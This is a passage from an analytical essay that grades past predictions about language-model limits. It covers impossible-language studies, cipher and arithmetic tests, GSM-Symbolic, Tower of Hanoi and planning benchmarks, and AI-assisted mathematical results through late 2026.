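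| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Same shuffle for all sentences of one length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Reversal from a random point onwards | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models learn impossible languages nearly as well as possible ones, provided the alteration follows a rule. This would support Chomsky's claim. They attribute the change to model size, but size can't be the only cause, because the smallest Qwen model has a much smaller gap on the counting rule than a Llama model six times as large. A bigger problem is that Llama and Qwen had already learned English from trillions of tokens, so they only had to learn how the altered text differed from English, which is easier than learning an impossible language from scratch.

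The verdict on "equal facility" is "open". Small models usually learn thoroughly scrambled text less well, but the results conflict for milder changes, and none of these studies includes Hunter's comparison for counting. Linguists also disagree about what the test should include. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) points out that there is still no solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar.

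### Can a model explain a sentence?

Current chatbots interpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" correctly. Their answers may come from discussions of the sentence in their training data, since Chomsky had written about it in print decades before the essay.

*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023, later extended to newer systems) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 120 new problems written for the study. Three graduate students in linguistics graded each answer as correct or incorrect by majority vote.

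One problem used the sentence "Eliza wanted her cast out". Eliza may want a medical cast removed, or she may want another woman expelled. The models had to say whether the sentence was ambiguous and draw a tree for each reading, showing how the words group into phrases. All four recognized the ambiguity, but only o1 drew trees that properly showed it. GPT-3.5 labelled "her cast out" as a noun phrase in both of its trees. o1 did make a nonstandard choice, labelling "out" as an adjective.

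Another set of problems tested recursion, where a phrase contains another phrase of the same kind. The models had to identify it, name its type, draw it and add another layer. In the phonology problems, they received 40 invented words and had to work out which sound changed, what it became and where. o1 did far better than the other models at drawing trees and finding sound rules, though Beguš and colleagues say its work was often far from perfect.

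The sound rules come closest to what the essay meant by explanation. Such a rule also predicts how words outside the list would sound, and a model can't look it up because the researchers invented the words. The explanation is modest, however, because o1 was applying methods from linguistics textbooks. Beguš and colleagues leave open whether a model could devise a new theory.

Futrell and Mahowald describe an odder test, which other researchers had designed to show that models lack grammar. The model must pretend that "glart" can mean a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, and then say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that it might change if "glart" worked like the Spanish "me gusta", where the thing liked is the subject.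 Futrell and Mahowald don't generally recommend judging models by single prompts, and this one shows only that the model could answer correctly once.

The essay's claim that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax" failed within about 18 months, when OpenAI released the version of o1 that Beguš and colleagues tested. The essay also said that correct explanations "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". That claim is "open" for pure language models, because o1 had further training in reasoning and the other three models did much worse. The objection that a model can state a correct explanation without really explaining anything is rated "not a prediction".

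### What models can tell linguists about children

Futrell and Mahowald's general position, in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), is that language models cannot replace theories of grammar but do show that a learner with weak built-in biases can learn a great deal of grammar. GPT-2, for instance, nearly always gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", although "cabinet" is the nearer noun. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with replies from other researchers.

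They also warn against treating a sentence's probability as a measure of its grammaticality. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹, 64 times that of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the grammatical sentence has rarer words. A fair test must therefore compare sentences that differ only in their grammar.

Johan Bolhuis and colleagues replied that the models are "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of text, whereas the human mind builds sentences from nested structures. Futrell and Mahowald answered that a system trained on strings of words can still learn nested structure, just as children learn grammar from a stream of sound. Experiments can test whether a given model has done so. Their reply answers the point about probability well, but it doesn't address the amount of text.

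Bowers and Mitchell write that models need many orders of magnitude more language than infants do. Yang and colleagues estimate a child's input over the first two to five years at about 10 million words, while Meta trained Llama 3.2 on about 9 trillion tokens. Even if a model's grammar is perfect, its success with that much data is little evidence of how a child learns from so much less.

Researchers have responded by training models on far less text. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), models trained on 10 million words chose the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than chance, without direct examples of the rules in question. But on some questions containing a clause such as "that the cat chased", models trained on 100 million words were still close to chance. The essay's contrast between children, who learn grammar from "minuscule data", and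 programs that need enormous amounts has therefore held. Companies have got around this limit on how efficiently models learn by using more text.

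## Altered puzzles and rare answers

Chomsky and his co-authors argued from how language models are trained that there are things the models could never do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, started from the same fact and drew a more modest conclusion, which has held up much better. They compare a language model to the human back, which evolved in animals that walked on four legs and gives people trouble because they walk on two. Developers train a model to predict internet text and then use it for other tasks, so its errors on those tasks should show traces of that training.

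They predict only that one task is harder than another for a language model, and they say explicitly that they are not calling any task impossible.

### Why a likely answer should be easier

Some tasks have a single right answer, which is right no matter how common it is in text. McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would still do better on these tasks when the answer was a likely string of words.

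The paper's main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and counting 13 places again recovers the message. The procedure works equally well whether or not the message makes sense.

A language model, however, looks for the most probable text to follow the cipher. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory:

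P(message | cipher) is proportional to P(cipher | message) × P(message)

The first factor measures how well a message fits the cipher, and the second measures how likely the message is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every message except the right one, so the second has no effect. An imperfect decoder gives near misses some probability, so the second factor can determine the answer.

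In one test message, some names were "chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead. In the cipher, the two words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model's decoding gives the correct letter a 95% probability, but that "changed" is 100 times as likely as "chanted" in such a sentence. The odds are then 100 × 0.05 to 1 × 0.95, or about five to one in favour of the wrong word. If decoding gave the correct letter a 99.9% probability, the odds would be about ten to one in favour of the right word, so better decoding shrinks the effect without quite removing it.

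GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones made by scrambling the words. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. McCoy and colleagues tested five models on several such tasks, and the effect of likelihood was statistically significant in all but two combinations of model and task. In one of those two, the model got everything wrong.

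They also predicted that models would do worse on rare versions of a task, even if these were no more complicated. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers, a shift of three is famous because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of one is the obvious textbook example. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three shifts and below 3% on all the others. It was reasonably good at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. When it could not decode a message, it often produced a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be" for a sentence about a university professor. An earlier version of the study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), also records GPT-4 writing about decryption when the hidden message was unrelated to it, probably because the instructions had mentioned a cipher.

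The low scores mean little, because McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models would make mistakes and mostly asked for the answer without letting the model work through the steps. GPT-4 scored much higher on ciphers when it was allowed to work step by step, but it still found likely messages and common shifts easier. More seriously, next-word prediction may not be the specific cause. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the statistics of text would probably favour likely answers too. People may do the same to some extent, since a hurried reader could easily take "chanted" for "changed", but the study did not test people on these tasks.

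OpenAI's o1 was a harder test, because its developers had also trained it to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a preview version of o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. But most of the gaps between common and rare tasks had closed. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of a list of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters, though using second letters took far more tokens. Some gaps returned on harder problems, such as sorting a list in which every word began with "i", where o1 was better at alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order.

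The forecast held for the models that McCoy and colleagues tested, up to o1. This is one of the few cases in which someone used the training task to predict a specific, surprising error and then found it. But the forecast was about where accuracy would drop. Three other groups of experiments became famous as evidence for the stronger claim that models succeed by retrieving solutions they have seen before and do not reason at all.

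### Changed numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems, and by 2024 the best models answered nearly all of them correctly. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) suspected that many of the questions were in the models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. The steps needed to solve a question stayed the same, so a model that worked through them should have done about as well as before.

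Some models did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% on the 100 original questions to an average of 79.1%. Others hardly changed. Llama 3 8B went from 74% to 74.6%, and GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%.

In a second test, the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer, and accuracy fell much further. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Compared with the ordinary GSM8K questions, accuracy fell by 65.7 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, 32 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for the preview version of o1. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause usually made little difference,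 though it helped a few of the weaker models a great deal.

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

The results for changed numbers support this only weakly. With only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a standard error of more than three points, so a drop of a few points may be chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the original 25 models, using a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that they chose similar ranges. Adjusting for the larger numbers explained the change in four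 of the eight models. A non-significant result from 100 questions doesn't prove that there was no effect, but it does mean that a small drop can't be assumed to be real. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, another critique, points out that nearly all the open models in the study were small.

The 32-point fall with irrelevant clauses is too large to be noise. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about tests run in 2026, suggests that many of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant. Apple had not released those questions, so the post used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's study. GPT-5.5 was then used to remove every question in which a sensible person might use the extra information. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets had been reviewed and confirmed as two-pointers, which could change a points total.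 Only 117 questions were left. On these, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between zero and two percentage points of accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

The sample is small, but large enough to reveal a drop close to GPT-4o's original one. The filtering is a bigger worry, because a language model may have removed the clauses that mislead language models, whether or not they would mislead a person. Claude Opus also audited the questions and kept 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the questions Opus kept, but both auditors could share the same blind spots. Even if the explanation is right, the kiwi answer is still wrong, because small kiwis should be counted.

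*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 questions and found that distracting context caused a collapse in only one of its models, GPT-4o mini. The verdict on irrelevant clauses is therefore "held for a time". The broader hypothesis was about "current" models, and Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal. By that definition, the hypothesis may have been true of the 2024 models, but it does not describe later ones that have proved open conjectures in mathematics.

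### Taller towers and impossible crossings

Four of the same researchers returned to the question in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and almost always wrong with eight or more.

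In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a version with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

Shojaee and colleagues also found that as a puzzle approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of its token budget left. Even giving the model the solution procedure, so that it only had to carry out the steps, did not help. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

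The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- The models were running into limits on the length of their output, or stopping early because they expected to. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- With a three-seat boat, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them.
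- When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles is right. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version of their paper, though they explained the change only by saying that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs. They also noted that the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

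Shojaee and colleagues had the stronger argument about output length. A move takes about ten tokens, so by Lawsen's corrected figures, all the moves for a 12-disk tower fit within a 64,000-token limit. With eight disks, the models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of space. The program is also less impressive than it sounds, because textbooks have used the Tower of Hanoi to teach programming for decades. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a model could easily have memorized the code.

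They then asked how anyone could expect a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps to write complex code. METR's tests of coding agents show that the implied forecast was wrong. A model can be bad at writing out hundreds of nearly identical moves and still be good at programming.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove output length as a factor, they had the model solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found a limit of seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

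On the river crossing, Gemini reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The puzzle is easy with four seats, so this result is not a complete rebuttal. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The solution takes 197 crossings, but they all repeat this method. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where no such shortcut works, so the number of moves is evidently a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

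Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river crossing. They suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data. McCoy and colleagues gave the same explanation for lower accuracy on rare ciphers. It accounts for a dip in accuracy without implying a fundamental barrier.

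### Blocks with meaningless names

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues had been testing models on planning since 2022. One of their early papers was titled *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. Their standard test, PlanBench, includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the player has four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), can hold only one block at a time, and can't take a block that has another on top of it. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes the group's usual set as 600 problems with three to five blocks.

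One of the group's tests, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the puzzle the same but replaces the words that describe it. The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the puzzle's logical structure. A model that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks should do much worse.

The group examined reasoning models separately in a 2024 paper on o1's ability to plan, which Shojaee and colleagues cite as showing a significant improvement over earlier models. Some later models have improved further. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash on its own averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, and its scores varied little across the sets. GPT-5.4 did less well on its own, scoring far below what it achieved with the paper's planning method.

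Five blocks is a small puzzle, and the PlanBench problems have been public for years. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), later extended to newer models, avoided both weaknesses by using 360 newly generated tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each task also had a second version in which random strings replaced all the names. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

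| System | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved a few tasks with familiar names and none without them, as one would expect if Kambhampati's group was right about the models of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than a planner that had won an international competition, and solved only 6% fewer when the names were replaced with meaningless ones.

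In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognized the disguised puzzles, identifying Blocksworld and three other kinds of task from their structure alone. It never identified the other four kinds. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group when they were disguised, going from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognized and from 141 to 134 on the kinds it didn't, so recognition can't explain its success.

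Conventional planners still have some advantages. They often solve a task within seconds on one ordinary processor, while the models need banks of specialized chips. They are also much better at finding the shortest plan, which this study did not require. Lawsen had made the same distinction when criticizing Apple's block-stacking puzzle, whose prompt asked for the fewest possible moves. Finding the shortest plan is far harder than finding any plan that works.

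"Can't plan" was an accurate description of language models for a time, from 2022 to 2024. A more general argument, which Corrêa and colleagues also describe, failed. According to that argument, language models cannot work through the many steps that planning requires because they are sophisticated pattern matchers.

In the same study, several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for a task about lifts. This shows that reasoning models in general don't break down after a hundred or so moves, so the verdict on the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported, taken as a general limit, is "held for a time". None of the eight kinds of task is the Tower of Hanoi, so the study doesn't show how many disks these models could manage.

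McCoy and colleagues' more modest forecast also fits the newest of these models. Replacing the names in a task with random strings doesn't change the problem for a conventional planner, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 14 fewer tasks with the random names. It also wrote much more reasoning to solve the ones it did, sometimes until it reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

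## New mathematics and the claim that models only remix

People already know how to solve a puzzle with changed names or numbers, but not an open problem in mathematics. The open problem is therefore a better test of the idea that language models only rearrange what people have already written. The best-known version of that idea is in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a 2023 New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang.

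### The photocopier that changed numbers

Chiang begins with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company in 2013. The floor plan of a house gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine stored similar-looking patches of a page only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same patch. This is lossy compression, which shrinks a file by permanently discarding detail. The wrong numbers were printed clearly, so the error was harder to notice than a smudge would have been.

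Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry jpeg of all the text on the Web". It has kept much of the information but few of the exact words, so it has to reconstruct the rest. Nobody notices the blur because the result is grammatical. Chiang explained hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, as errors of the same kind as the copied 14.13. He also thought the blur made ChatGPT look cleverer than it was. We assume that students who put an idea in their own words have understood it, but ChatGPT may reword a text only because it didn't store the original. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) called the analogy brilliant.

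Chiang wrote that the best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums would be to derive the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, so he did not see compression and understanding as opposites. A language model's training loss, measured in bits, is the length of the compressed text, because an efficient code needs −log₂ q bits to store a token to which the model gave probability q. If the sums have four-digit answers, a model that guesses needs about 13 bits for each answer, or 1.6 megabytes for a million, while a model that can add needs almost none.

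Arithmetic was Chiang's test of whether a model had found the principle behind its examples, and GPT-3 failed it on longer numbers. Later models pass, including some without instruction tuning. In a test Willison published, a model solved 167 of 169 problems with numbers of up to 13 digits, writing out steps such as "write 5, carry 1". The verdict on Chiang's arithmetic example is "held for a time".

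Chiang's essay also suggested a second test of a model, which was whether a company would train its next model on the first one's output. He suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. Companies now do it routinely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on worked answers that its reasoning model R1 had written. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text.

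Chiang compared ChatGPT to a JPEG of the web. A JPEG never contains more than the original picture. If the same were true of language models, they could not produce a correct result that was missing from the web. Chiang was describing the ChatGPT of early 2023 and didn't draw that conclusion outright, so the analogy itself is "not a prediction", but other experts went further.

### What experts said models could not discover

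The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik were the most cautious. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), they asked people and models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which has more in common with a compass, and a round-bottomed teapot, which can be used to trace a circle. Children chose the useful object more often than the models did. The researchers suggested that machines may need more than text and images to achieve "the kinds of innovation that a small child can produce".

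In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg rejected the view that AI can generate new knowledge, calling AI "largely backward looking and imitative". They argued that a model trained on what people had written before the Wright brothers flew would have repeated the prevailing doubts about powered flight.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, predicted a different limit in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. He expected current methods to lead to "yes-men on servers", which answer questions well but don't ask questions nobody has thought of.

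### From cap sets to open problems

A language model had already helped to produce new mathematics before the last two of these statements. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). They used it on several problems, including the search for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each direction, chosen so that no three lie in a line. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set then known had 496.

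FunSearch gave a language model two earlier programs for choosing points, labelled as versions 0 and 1, and the first line of version 2. The model wrote the rest of version 2. Other software ran it, scored the result and put the better programs into later prompts. After many rounds, the system produced a program that built a cap set of 512 points.

The model was literally doing autocomplete, and the result was new. But it also produced many useless programs, which the scoring software separated from the good ones. People chose the problem and wrote the part of the program that stayed fixed.

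In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Each solved five of the six problems, writing proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, later told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had reached gold. The problems were new, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. But the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so the Olympiad tested reasoning rather than the discovery of new mathematics.

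Within a year, AI models were also solving open problems. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that in July 2026 an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials from 1939. OpenAI then published ten results from an internal model on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems the model had failed to solve, so its success rate can't be calculated.

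The next release, on 6 October, did allow such a calculation. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Among the results without one, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, a much simpler arrangement than FunSearch's long cycle of variation and selection.

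### A result against expert opinion

One discovery from the same week bears directly on the argument about the Wright brothers, because it contradicted what most experts believed.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The answer is yes for −7, 2, 5 and 9, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and searches from both ends for two others that cancel it. This takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of work, researchers had made only slight improvements to either method. They came to conjecture that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and used the two conjectures to argue that many other problems were also hard.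 Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that calls both conjectures widely believed and endorses them.

Both conjectures were false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, give algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The saving has no practical use. Even for a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the first algorithm would save less than 2% of the running time before counting its enormous fixed overhead. The result matters because it removes the evidence that many other problems were hard and speeds up the problems that are equivalent to these two.

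Claude found the central algorithm. Researchers had already shown how to convert both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only some entries of the product matter. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a way to compute the whole product by repeatedly splitting it into smaller parts, using an identity discovered by Arnold Schönhage. Claude's algorithm follows the same procedure but skips every part that contributes only to unwanted entries. Skipping those parts wouldn't save enough computation with most known methods of multiplying matrices. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the approach with other identities and failed.

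An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model developed the algorithm instead, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. Anthropic then gave the proof to the two computer scientists, who simplified it, removed its reliance on random choices and extended it to further problems. After they finished their paper, another run of an internal model proved the main results in Lean.

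Vassilevska Williams later tested how much the discovery depended on human work. A former student of hers had written private notes on the same approach by 2023 but had not found an identity that worked. She gave two public Claude models those notes, Coppersmith's paper and a third paper with related conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures in under half an hour, and a second prompt led each to the algorithm needed for 3SUM. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts. She ran the test with the notes only once on each model, but the contrast suggests that the models relied heavily on the human idea. The internal model had reached the result without such a prompt.

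Every ingredient of the algorithm was in the literature, so "remix" is a fair description of it. But the literature also contained the opinion that no such algorithm existed. When Vassilevska Williams asked the public models to draw the final conclusion, they did so, then expressed doubt because it was so surprising. Their doubt shows a tendency to repeat accepted opinion, but that tendency didn't stop them from deriving a result that contradicted accepted opinion. Felin and Holweg's claim that AI cannot generate new knowledge failed, at least in mathematics, where a proof can settle a question whatever people believe. These results don't test the claim for inventions that also need experiments, such as the aeroplane.

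Later in October, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved a third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, it takes exponential time in the worst case to decide whether a set of logical conditions, each involving three variables, can all be true at once. An internal Claude model found this algorithm too, and the result also has a Lean proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

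The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. This would limit how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from the standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by 38,263. The hypothesis implies an error of at most about 1.1 million there, and a similar limit for numbers far too large to check.

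Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an unreleased Claude model's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model didn't prove it, but it raised the share of nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* responded that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a reasonable reading of the August result, since the hypothesis covers all the nontrivial zeros, but the proof came about three months later.

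Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. Unlike the 3SUM discovery, it involved a lot of human direction. Alpöge had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student. He and Claude had been trying to combine two ideas in a simpler setting, and he identified where the combination might carry over to the actual problem. The proof adapts an argument that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, but an important part of Stepanov's method has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude worked out much of the replacement for that part, using areas of mathematics in which Alpöge says he is not an expert. He released the proof before he had mastered all of it.

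The first version of the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers established within a day that it was correct. They confirmed that Lean's standard library of mathematics states the hypothesis properly, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools then compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the library's statement, in case the code proved something subtly different. Several independent programs also checked the proof itself, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

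*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Explaining the proof has been slower. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide from 22 November still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

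Chiang's photocopier is a poor model for any of this. A lossy copy is dangerous because its errors look plausible, but Lean checks whether each step follows logically. If one step had contained an error like the photocopier's, which printed 14.13 in place of 17.42, the proof would have failed. There was also no original on the web for Claude to copy.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Famous successes could be exceptions that companies chose to publicize, so it helps to start from a list of problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and checked which had been resolved. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

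The ranking measures how much attention a problem has received, not how deep it is. Problems that many papers mention also tend to have many related partial results and techniques, which probably helps a system trained on those papers. The count includes solutions that people found with heavy AI assistance as well as those that AI found alone. Even so, a jump of this size would be hard to explain without AI.

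Models do more than search for counterexamples, which can be a matter of trying many candidates and so might be explained as mere recombination. djbinder found that among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release.

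### Does "remix" rule anything out?

Part of Bender's 2026 reply was that the word "stochastic" in "stochastic parrot" had always allowed for new combinations. This is true, and even GPT-2 wrote sentences that nobody had written before. But new combinations are easy to produce, and almost all of them are worthless as mathematics. The 2021 description also included the word "haphazardly", and a haphazard process would have essentially no chance of assembling thousands of lines of valid proof. Producing such a proof depends mostly on selecting the right combination, which the word "remix" doesn't describe.

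Human mathematicians also recombine. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recalls the common wisdom that mathematicians "only have a few tricks in their bag". His own trick involves replacing a geometric object with one from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said could hardly be further apart, and he called the solutions deeply creative. A critic could fairly answer that the trick was Sauer's, but if applying a known technique where nobody had thought to use it counts as remixing, so does much of the best human mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson also writes of "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers, though he says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them.

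A deflationist's stronger reply is that plain text prediction didn't produce these results. Developers had trained the models on problems with checkable answers. The models generated millions of tokens exploring possible solutions, proof checkers could flag wrong steps, and in some cases a mathematician guided them. This is correct, so the verdict depends on the type of system. For pure language models, the claim that they cannot produce new mathematics is "open". FunSearch comes closest to refuting it, but scoring software selected among the model's outputs. For the reasoning models and agents that people use, the claim has "failed". Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik had suggested only that text and images might not be enough, and the later systems had more than that, so their suggestion is also "open".

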